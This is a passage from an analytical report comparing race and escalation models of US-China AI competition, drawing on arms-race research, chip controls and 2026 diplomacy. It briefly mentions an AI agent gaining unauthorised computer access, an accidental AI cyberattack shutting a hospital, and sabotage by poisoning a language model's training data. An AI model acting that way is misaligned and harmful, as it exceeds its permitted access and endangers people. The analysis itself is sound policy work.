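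The two kinds of concentration can reinforce each other. A leader's promise not to exploit future strength is more believable if courts, a legislature or the armed forces could enforce it. A rival that saw those checks disappear would have more reason to fear the leader's future power, which would worsen the commitment problem. Delaney suggests building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Such a system could restore a check that human officials once provided, but a rival would need proof that the leader could not retrain it.

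Concentration of power could also make war less likely in some cases. A leader who does not fear losing office can back down in a crisis without being punished, and does not need a foreign war to win support at home.

There is very little evidence for weighing these effects. No government has replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI, and the RAND exercises record only what people recommended in an imagined crisis. The history of democracies is only a rough guide. Democracies have rarely fought one another but have often fought other states, so checks on leaders do not prevent war in general. Throughout that history, every government, however autocratic, also needed many people to fight for it.

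## What past arms races show about war

States have armed against each other many times since 1816, so researchers can test the link between arming and war. Political scientists have argued about the results since 1979. In most studies, they start with militarised disputes, in which one government openly threatens, displays or uses force against another, and count how many became wars.

### Counting disputes that became wars

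Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre borrows, published the first striking result in 1979. Paul Diehl repeated Wallace's test in 1983 with different coding. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) applied several measures to several sets of disputes. The table gives Wallace's main count and one comparison from each of the other two studies.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
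|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before a dispute and multiplied the two rates, so that the result would be high only if both sides were arming quickly. But growth of 40 per cent on one side and 3 per cent on the other gives 120, almost the same as 11 per cent on both sides (121), so the measure could count a one-sided build-up as a race. He concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might well play a central part in causing it.

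Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's index, whose values Wallace had not published. Diehl and other critics also objected that most of the evidence came from the two world wars, because Wallace had split each of them into pairs of states. A war between three allies and three enemies contains nine pairs, so one outbreak can count as nine wars. Some pairs, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, began fighting each other only after the wider war was under way.

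With Diehl's coding, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance, and about three-quarters of the wars had no arms race before them. But only 13 of his disputes followed an arms race. If the true rates were the 26 and 8 per cent that Sample later found, a study of that size would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

For the comparison in the table, Sample applied Diehl's own measure of an arms race to a larger set of disputes between major powers. Of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race, 14 became wars, compared with about 6 expected if arms races and war were unrelated. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 3,000 tries. She found a positive link between arms races and war whichever measure and set of disputes she used, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference.

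Wallace was therefore probably right that disputes are more likely to end in war after an arms race, but badly wrong about how much more likely. Even in Sample's figures, 39 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and 17 of the 31 wars began without an arms race.

Her later work narrowed the finding. According to Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who review this research in an article on Greece and Turkey, she found the link among major powers only before 1945. Races between a major and a minor power were also unlikely to be associated with war. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation for the change, but this is hard to test because major powers have fought so few wars with each other since 1945. The American missile build-up that followed the supposed missile gap is one of the post-war races that ended peacefully.

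### The disputes that never happened

A study that samples only disputes can't count those that arming prevented. Suppose that of 100 pairs of states that arm, 10 have a dispute and 3 go to war, while of 100 pairs that do not arm, 40 have a dispute and 4 go to war. The armed pairs fight fewer wars, but arming would look three times as dangerous in such a study, because 30 per cent of the armed pairs' disputes become wars, compared with 10 per cent of the other pairs' disputes.

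To avoid this problem, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races without looking at whether a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, pairs of states whose leaders saw each other as enemies, between 1816 and 1993. They counted an arms race when both sides increased military spending or personnel by at least 8 per cent a year for three years or more and historical evidence suggested that they were arming against each other. They found 71 races, which are listed in *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, a data file in the research software peacesciencer. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and to go to war, and Gibler and colleagues found no sign that arming deterred either.

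Some of the 71 are doubtful. *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, the documentation of a later data set, notes that the "race" between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944 took place during a war between them, so it was mobilisation. In the 1970s race between Ethiopia and Somalia, the figures show Somalia arming for only one year. The later data set leaves out such cases and uses newer figures. In it, 20 of the 95 confrontations (21 per cent) that followed a mutual build-up became wars with at least 1,000 deaths, compared with 180 of the other 2,229 (8 per cent). These rates are close to Sample's, but they again cover only confrontations that occurred, so they can't show whether arming prevented any.

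*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, points the other way. It follows 161 countries over 75 years and finds that those that spent more were no more likely to be in a conflict in the next two or three years. Ten years after a 12 per cent rise in spending, conflict was about 2 per cent less likely than average, a fall from about 26 to 25.5 per cent of country-years. Most of those conflicts were civil wars. For pairs of states, the paper finds no significant effect of joint spending on direct conflict. It finds a modest reduction only when it includes indirect conflict, such as one state supporting the other's enemies, and that result is based on 61 conflicts.

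Benmelech and Monteiro disagree less with Gibler and colleagues than it appears. They add the two states' budgets together, so a build-up by one state counts the same as a race between both. Their data also begin after the Second World War, when Sample no longer found a link among major powers. They find that extra spending is followed by less conflict in democracies and slightly more in autocracies, so the effect of arming may depend on what a government wants the weapons for.

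### Rivalry as a confounder

States that are already rivals have reasons both to arm and to fight. Suppose that rivals go to war 20 per cent of the time and other pairs of states 2 per cent, whether or not they arm. Suppose also that rivals make up 80 of every 100 pairs that arm, but only 10 of every 100 pairs that do not. The pairs that arm will then go to war about 16 per cent of the time, and the others about 4 per cent. Arming appears to quadruple the risk of war, although in this example it has no effect.

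The link between arms races and war remained when Gibler and colleagues compared rivals with other rivals, which would not have happened if rivalry were only a confounder. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found the link mainly within established rivalries. Rivalry therefore seems to make arming more dangerous as well as more common. Singer's formula for perceived threat would predict this, but the studies do not measure fear, so they can't confirm that fear is the reason.

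Comparing rivals also fails to account for changes in hostility within a rivalry. Greece and the Ottoman Empire, and later Turkey, were strategic rivals from 1827 to 1930. Nioutsikos and colleagues argue that a condition that lasts so long cannot explain why both sides armed in some years and not in others. A quarrel during the rivalry could have caused both the arming and a war. The issue in dispute may also be a confounder, since Rider's *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) finds that arms races are most likely where the stakes of the competition are salient.

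Controlling for rivalry can also hide part of a real effect of arming. One common measure of rivalry depends partly on how often two states have disputes, so if arming causes disputes, holding that measure constant removes part of arming's effect from the estimate. Sample nevertheless found that before 1946, build-ups were associated with escalation independently of rivalry.

### The steps to war

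In the steps-to-war account, arming is one part of a longer process in which each step makes war more likely. *Assessing the Steps to War* (Senese and Vasquez, 2005) explains that the process begins when two states claim the same land. Each tries to get its way by finding allies, standing firm in repeated disputes and building up its forces. These moves make the other side more hostile and strengthen hardliners at home, who then resist a compromise.

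In their later book, *The Steps to War*, Senese and Vasquez test this account on disputes from 1816 to 2001 and find that war becomes significantly more likely as the risk factors combine. Before the nuclear age, arms races also had a strong separate effect on the risk of war. On this account, an arms race between states without a territorial dispute, opposing alliances or a history of confrontation should be much less dangerous than one between states with all three.

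The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, reviewing the book, doubts that the steps cause war. One of the tests records whether a pair of states ever had alliances, repeated disputes or an arms race, but not the order of events. Two states that fought, then armed, and then settled their next dispute peacefully would look the same as two that armed and then fought. Governments may also arm because they expect a war, in which case the expectation explains both the arming and the war. Slantchev adds that the account describes rising hostility but not who decides to start fighting, or why.

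Nioutsikos and colleagues describe such a decision. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War of 1912–13, the Ottoman Empire set out to buy two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive after the Ottoman ones. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the head of the general staff, Ioannis Metaxas, began seriously considering a preventive war. Then the First World War began, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. Nioutsikos and colleagues think only this prevented the attack.

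The motive was the commitment problem, because Greece was about to lose its advantage at sea. A statistical study would count this episode as an arms race that did not lead to a new war between the two, and so as evidence that arming is harmless. The case also answers part of Slantchev's objection, because the Greek plan for war was a response to the Ottoman order.

### Cause, warning sign or link in a chain

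In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by asking whether the link between arming and war is direct, indirect or spurious (something else causes both). The answer determines how an analyst should draw a mediated escalation model and what an arms treaty could achieve.

| Role of arming | Arrows in the causal model | Likely effect of limiting arms |
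|---|---|---|
| A cause by itself | Arming → war | Less risk wherever states are arming |
| A sign of rivalry | Rivalry → arming; rivalry → war | No change in the risk of war |
| A link in a chain | Dispute → arming → perceived threat or a coming shift in power → war | Less risk, mostly between states with a serious dispute |

The evidence from before 1945 fits the chain best. Arming had some association with war even among rivals, but most arms races between enemies did not end in war. Sample's gap of 18 percentage points probably overstates the effect of arming, since rivalry and the expectation of war would both widen the gap. The evidence since 1945 is too limited to rule out that arming is only a sign of rivalry. Even then, arming could be a useful warning of war without being a cause of it.

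This history is less directly useful for race models, because none of the studies measured whether rivals neglected safety. The studies are relevant to the cost c in the RAND game, because c includes instability between great powers. If arming is only a sign of rivalry, accelerating adds nothing to that part of c. If arming is one of the steps that lead to war, c is larger between hostile states than between friendly ones, and a large enough c turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

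Even proof that arms races cause wars wouldn't show that arming was a mistake. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether a build-up is a state's best way to protect itself. A state facing a determined aggressor may have to arm, even if this could provoke a war, because the alternatives are worse.

### What carries over to AI

The historical studies count military budgets and soldiers, but most spending on AI is private and civilian. On Scharre's figures for 2020, American defence spending on AI research and development would have had to grow more than twelvefold in a year to raise the total defence budget by 8 per cent on its own. These studies could therefore miss two states that were racing hard in military AI, and could classify two others as racing because both were buying ships.

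Counting private investment too would create the opposite problem. If companies in two friendly countries each increased their AI spending by 50 per cent a year to win customers, the figures would look like an intense arms race. Nioutsikos and colleagues address a similar difficulty by looking for years in which both states' military spending grew faster than its average for that phase of their relationship. An analyst of AI could likewise look for growth beyond the industry's general trend, then check government records for evidence that a rival's programme prompted it.

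Budgets are also a poor measure of quality. The political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races to have more weapons from races to have better ones, and competition in military AI is mostly the second kind. New software could make an existing fleet of drones much more dangerous at almost no cost. Spending per soldier, which some researchers use as a rough measure of quality, would not reflect that change. Spending data are poor even for conventional forces. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that gaps and errors in the data threaten the validity of existing findings.

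Studies of pairs of states may also miss military AI that spreads through coalitions. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge. A state could gain from an ally's battlefield experience without raising its own budget, and its rival might respond to the whole group.

The change after 1945 is a more serious obstacle, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. If an analyst used Sample's 26 and 8 per cent as the chances that an AI-era dispute between them would become a war, the estimate would depend on a link she found among major powers only before nuclear weapons existed.

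## Testing both models on the United States and China

The AI competition between the United States and China differs in many ways from past arms races, so the two governments' conduct is the most direct evidence for either model. A race model assumes that both governments want to finish first, which may not be true.

### What each government wants

American officials often say they are in a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Rendall and colleagues record. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on its cover, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott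 Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026).

American policy has been less consistent. In the summer of 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China, which angered many security experts in Washington. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the US government has not consistently raced. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate all the others would have little reason to sell AI training chips to its main rival, unless it thought the chips were too weak to matter.

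Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to get there first.

Other analysts describe China as more interested in diffusion, the spread of AI through industry and public services. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) reports that China accounts for over 70 per cent of AI patent filings worldwide and is building its models into ports and power grids in countries in its Belt and Road programme. The United States still leads in the most cited research. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that Western policy focuses too narrowly on chips, cloud computing and models while China quietly positions itself in the layers beneath them. These activities don't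 establish what China's leaders want, because a government preparing to race for superintelligence might also file patents and build power grids.

There is evidence on the other side. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). *AI and Global Security* (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a few companies and the other between the superpowers.

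The military evidence is the strongest, because a contest over the speed of decisions is a race even if nobody is pursuing superintelligence. The other evidence shows that China wants to be a leading AI power, which Rendall and colleagues do not deny. Their conclusion also covers only current, public behaviour. While China is behind, a plan to catch up and a plan to win would look much the same from outside.

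The RAND game changes when the two countries have different aims. Suppose that arriving first rather than second is worth 80 to the United States, as in the earlier example, but only 10 to China, which cares mostly about using AGI. With x = 0.3 and c = 10, the reward for accelerating is 16 for the United States and 2 for China. The United States accelerates whatever China does. China would prefer that both countries stay cautious, but it still gains 2 by accelerating in reply. If a crash programme also slowed the spread of AI through Chinese industry, and China lost more than 2 as a result, it would do better to stay cautious even as the United States accelerated.

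A race model can therefore represent a situation in which only one country is racing. It can also represent the danger Rendall and colleagues warn of, that talk of a race pushes China into one. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the winner would dominate everyone else, their reward for accelerating could rise from 2 to 16.

### Who promotes the idea of a race

In the 2026 book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a paper released in April 2026, he and three colleagues describe technology companies as power brokers in this supposed race.

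One of those colleagues summarises much of the paper's argument in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It describes how technology firms promoted the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued against AI safety regulation because, he said, the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance.

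American AI companies have much to gain from the idea of an arms race. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls it a "critical asset" for them because it brings government patronage. It can also protect them from regulation. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the example of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

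The story may be true even if its promoters profit from it, and Rendall and colleagues accept that some of them probably believe it. Ó hÉigeartaigh has better evidence that American companies did much to spread the story than that it is wrong. The record of advertisements and testimony supports the first claim. The second depends on what China is doing, and the evidence there is mostly the absence of visible signs of a race to superintelligence.

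Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, also complicates the claim that the story is almost entirely American. He argues that officials and companies in both countries cite competition as a reason not to regulate. Both authors could be right, because a Chinese company can fear falling behind its American rivals without expecting superintelligence or world domination.

### Whether the rhetoric changed Chinese policy

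In the coordination game, American rhetoric would make Chinese officials think the United States is less likely to be cautious, so they would speed up. In a mediated escalation model, it would make the United States seem more hostile to them, so they might also arm, look for allies or put forces on alert.

The timing gives little support to either account. China set its goal for 2030 seven years before the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project, so the recent rhetoric cannot have created that goal. The rhetoric could have changed how urgently China pursued it, but Rendall and colleagues still see no race to superintelligence after years of such talk.

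The summer of 2025 comes closest to an experiment, because American words and actions conflicted. The administration announced a plan to win the race and, at about the same time, decided to let Nvidia sell more chips to China. If Chinese policy followed American actions, China should have welcomed the chips. Instead, its government summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged security risk in them, which the company denied. UTS (2025) expected China to ban the chips from government and defence purchases and to push harder for self-sufficiency.

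Hostile rhetoric could explain that reaction, but so could China's long-standing wish to stop depending on a foreign supplier that Washington could cut off again. China had already been under export controls for almost three years. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that China simply mirrors each American move, but it does not show how much of the reaction was due to the slogan and how much to the earlier controls.

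Better evidence would come from Chinese budget decisions or internal discussions that cite American statements. Without it, the safest reading is that the rhetoric has accompanied Chinese policy and may have hardened it. That reading supports neither model, because both predict a stronger reaction than outsiders can see.

### The chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The main later steps, and what China did soon afterwards, were:

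| Date | American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, covering chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first ones | Licence requirement for graphite exports |
| December 2024 | Further limits on equipment and memory chips | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
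| Mid-2025 | Decision to resume H20 sales | Summons to Nvidia |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for advanced chips sent to five other countries | Threat of countermeasures |

In a race model, the controls matter because they preserve a lead. McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that what matters most is a country's total computing power, which depends on the number and quality of the chips it can make. He says that regulation has split chip production into two systems, and that Chinese designers can no longer use TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, to make their AI chips.

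According to a debater quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that his problem was bans on advanced chips, not money, and that his company had to use twice as much computing power to get the same results.

It is less clear whether the controls preserved the American lead. Abiri cites a 2025 survey of the field showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. UTS described Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to the best American ones, though McGuire doubts that Huawei can catch Nvidia. The gap might have closed faster without the controls, and tests of single models do not measure how many copies a country can run, but controls meant to preserve a lead should eventually produce a visible one.

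Even if the controls widened the American lead, they would improve safety less if they also made China more hostile. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. If the controls doubled the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2 while enmity stayed at 0.5, the safety level would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. If they also doubled enmity to 1, it would stay at 0.2. The enmity that matters here is the follower's, because the leader gives up safety only to stop the follower from overtaking. The benefit of the controls therefore depends partly on how China feels about them, which race models usually take as given.

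The model also predicts that a country with a comfortable lead will use some of it for safety. In November 2026, Trump said the United States was leading "by a lot", yet he supported AI regulation only if it would not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A race model would predict that reluctance from a leader who thought his lead was small. His November condition was about money and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

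Under a mediated escalation model, the question is instead how the controls affect China's fear of the United States. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which, as Washington takes harsher steps to hold back Chinese AI, a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, partly because so many of the world's advanced chips come from the island.

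The responses in the table escalate from a legal complaint in 2022 to an outright ban in 2024. The escalation then stopped, at least for a time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and that the two governments extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027. Tariffs make the pattern harder to interpret, because China also uses its minerals as leverage in trade disputes unrelated to AI.

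### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump was to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, China, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Its latest rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

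If fear of the United States drives Chinese policy, a move like this should have soured the summit. China's commerce ministry did threaten countermeasures. But Xi met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader, and China's official account of their talks did not mention chips. Xi said the two countries should prevent escalation and manage the differences they could not yet resolve.

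The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions within the American administration, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. In Singer's terms, Beijing raises its estimate of American intent less when it attributes a rule to one faction than when it attributes the rule to the whole government. Trump also seems to have thought about how China would react. He put off tougher chip limits and told reporters that it was unwise to "insult China just before you get there".

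A mediated escalation model can accommodate this outcome, because warm relations between leaders can weaken the link from controls to fear. But a model that explains both anger and friendliness after the same kind of event is hard to refute. To make it testable, an analyst would have to say in advance how much reassurance would cancel how much pressure. The suspension of China's mineral ban was due to expire in late November, and this offered one such test. Garcia Herrero thought China should hold off on new controls on rare earths, another group of minerals, because the controls would destroy the truce.

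The controls have also coincided with the growth of rival groupings. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* compares Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. Pax Silica has 26 signatories and the Chinese organisation has 37 members. In the steps-to-war account, opposing alliances make war more likely, but these groupings are much looser than alliances. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding and contains no promise of mutual defence. Singapore, one of the five countries covered by the new chip rule, signed it and days later was discussing practical AI cooperation with China.

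China's choice of responses is the most useful evidence for telling the models apart. Building its own chips is what a race model would predict of a follower trying to stay in contention. Banning mineral exports does nothing to speed up Chinese AI, so a game in which each side chooses only its speed cannot represent the bans. The bans therefore show that such games leave out an important part of the rivalry, but not that the missing part is fear, because an unafraid government might use the same bans to bargain for better terms. Military preparations, or a link between chip rules and Chinese pressure on Taiwan, would be better evidence of fear.

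### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a separate channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

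The announcement did not give a starting date for the channel, define the incidents that would justify using it or list the information each side would share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

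A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the talks an "important pathway" for global AI governance, in which Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Reports of the Shenzhen summit mention no separate session of the dialogue, so the exchange due by November may have been the leaders' own conversation.

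Their main result on AI was a spoken understanding. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying only that AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

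A prisoner's dilemma predicts that neither country will agree to slow down, and neither did. It is also consistent with a hotline, which would barely slow either country down. In a coordination game, talks about testing could help by giving each side more reason to think the other is careful. A mediated escalation model predicts that governments worried about misunderstandings will look for ways to prevent them, and Bessent gave that reason for the dialogue. All three models fit the announcement, so it is weak evidence for any of them.

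The understanding on military AI is a slightly better test. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition", but keeping people in military decisions can slow those decisions, and Scharre's account of the security dilemma suggests that each side will be tempted to remove the people. The understanding includes no inspections, so either side could break it without the other knowing. Days after the September summit, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. The command could keep people in major decisions, but China might well doubt that it would. Liao warns that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations even when a person formally decides.

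### What an alert would reveal

The incident channel could eventually provide stronger evidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason for an alert would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

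Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Chinese officials think there is a 40 per cent chance it was a deliberate attack. Suppose they believe Washington would send an alert after 90 per cent of accidents and a false one after 10 per cent of attacks. An alert would lower their estimate to about 7 per cent. If they thought Washington would send a false alert after half of its attacks, the estimate would fall only to 27 per cent.

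If no alert came, their estimate of the chance of an attack would rise, in the first case from 40 to 86 per cent. A missed warning is therefore more dangerous when both sides trust the channel than when no channel exists. Triolo says that both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, Washington might say nothing because it did not know about an accident, and Beijing might take the silence as proof of an attack.

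An honest alert would expose a weakness in one of the sender's best systems, perhaps while its companies were competing for customers abroad, and might reveal what the system could do. A government that cared only about winning the race would prefer to keep quiet if it thought the rival would not find out, but one that feared the rival would mistake an accident for an attack would have a strong reason to send the warning. If either country used the channel to admit a serious failure that the other had not yet traced, that would be much better evidence that it feared escalation than its agreement to set up the channel.

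## Matching the model to the question

Most analysts need to explain only part of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. A regulator may want to know whether a company will skip tests before its next launch, while a defence ministry may want to know whether a rival will attack the country's data centres. Different people make these decisions, so the two questions call for different models.

### From a question to a model

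"Is AI competition dangerous?" is too vague for either kind of model. An analyst can make such a question answerable as follows:

1. Name a decision and who will make it. "The chief executive decides whether to launch before the tests are finished" is a decision, but "the race heats up" is not.
2. List the other actors who could affect the decision and what each can do. If they can only go faster or slower, a race model may be enough. If they can also attack, threaten or cut off supplies, it is not.
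3. Choose an outcome that observers could agree on, and a period.
4. Check the model's assumptions against the case.
5. Before looking at new evidence, write down what would make you switch models.

The choice of model often depends on the length of time being studied. Hostility between two governments changes little in the three months before a product launch, so an analyst can treat it as fixed, as race models do. Over ten years it may change a great deal, partly because of the race.

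| Assumption | How to check it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Race model: care takes time | Compare test schedules with launch dates | Look for other reasons for carelessness |
| Race model: arriving first pays | Estimate the customers or influence that the second to arrive would lose | Model each actor's decision separately |
| Mediated escalation model: leaders notice a rival's progress | Look for it in intelligence reports and budget requests | Drop the path through perceived threat |
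| Mediated escalation model: leaders expect to suffer from that progress | Look for plans to resist it, not just to copy it | Expect imitation or espionage rather than attack |

### Whether a developer will shorten its tests

Suppose a frontier developer has planned eight weeks of safety tests, and a regulator wants to know whether the developer will launch before the eight weeks are up. The outcome is the share of planned tests the developer completes. Competitors can influence the decision mainly by launching their own systems, so a race model is a sensible start.

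*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other companies hurry out releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. The paper doesn't measure this, but a regulator with access to test records could check it. If developers completed 90 per cent of planned tests when no competitor had launched a model in the previous month, and 60 per cent when one had, that would support the race model, unless something else explained both the launches and the skipped tests. For instance, a new generation of chips might lead several companies to finish models at the same time and leave them all short of testers.

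If developers completed 60 per cent of tests in both cases, competition might still be why they skipped the rest, because the pressure could be the same in both. The regulator would then have to compare developers that have close rivals with those that do not. If both groups skipped the same share of tests, the regulator should switch to a model of a single company weighing revenue against the risk of an accident.

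The Manhattan Project shows why this comparison matters. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to allow time for more calculations. Emery and colleagues say the government chose speed partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war, and a race with Germany can't explain those later risks.

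### Whether a government will attack data centres

Suppose a defence ministry wants to know whether a rival government will damage its country's AI data centres within three years. This question calls for a mediated escalation model because the rival can attack. Karl Mueller writes in Kreps and colleagues that for an attack to happen, competition over AI would have to make leaders more interested in using force, and deterrence would have to fail, so that they thought an attack was worth its risks.

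The ministry should estimate the chances of sabotage and open attack separately. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, to overt cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden. Bombing a data centre in the United States, however, would leave no doubt about who was responsible.

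If the feared attacker is China, the assumption that its leaders want to stop American progress is doubtful. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want to exploit AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first and then make better use of it. A government with that plan would rather steal from an American data centre than destroy it.

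A large open attack might not work either. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war. These arguments apply less to sabotage. Research reported in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) found that a saboteur needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples to corrupt a language model regardless of the size of its training set.

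Emery and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state receives imperfect information about a rival's weapons programme. In the model, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence alone. The ministry should therefore look for signs that the rival's leaders think a breakthrough is near. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, so the leaders' estimate could be badly wrong.

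The Iranian strikes of March 2026 are not good evidence for this model, because neither Iranian media nor Amazon suggested that Iran was trying to slow AI progress. Iran's Fars News Agency said the country had deliberately targeted an Amazon site in Bahrain to learn how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Amazon said only that a drone had landed near that site (Fortune, 2026, *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*).

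Better evidence would be a peacetime attack on a site where a company was training a frontier model, shortly before the attacker expected the training to finish. Even then, a state nearly level with its rival may sabotage it to win, and a race model that includes sabotage, such as Root's, could explain that. A state too far behind to win would be more likely to attack out of fear of what the winner would do.

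### Where the models disagree

In some race models, a large lead lets the leader be careful, but in a mediated escalation model it can give the follower a motive to attack. Both can be true because race models are usually based on the present gap, while the motive for preventive war comes from an expected change in the gap. A large lead is therefore safer if it has stopped growing.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals even if its lead kept growing. A public promise not to threaten their survival would be weak reassurance. An aggressive government would make the promise and then break it if dominating the rivals were worth 100 to it and the lost reputation were worth 5. A government's intentions can also change under a new leader or as it gains power.

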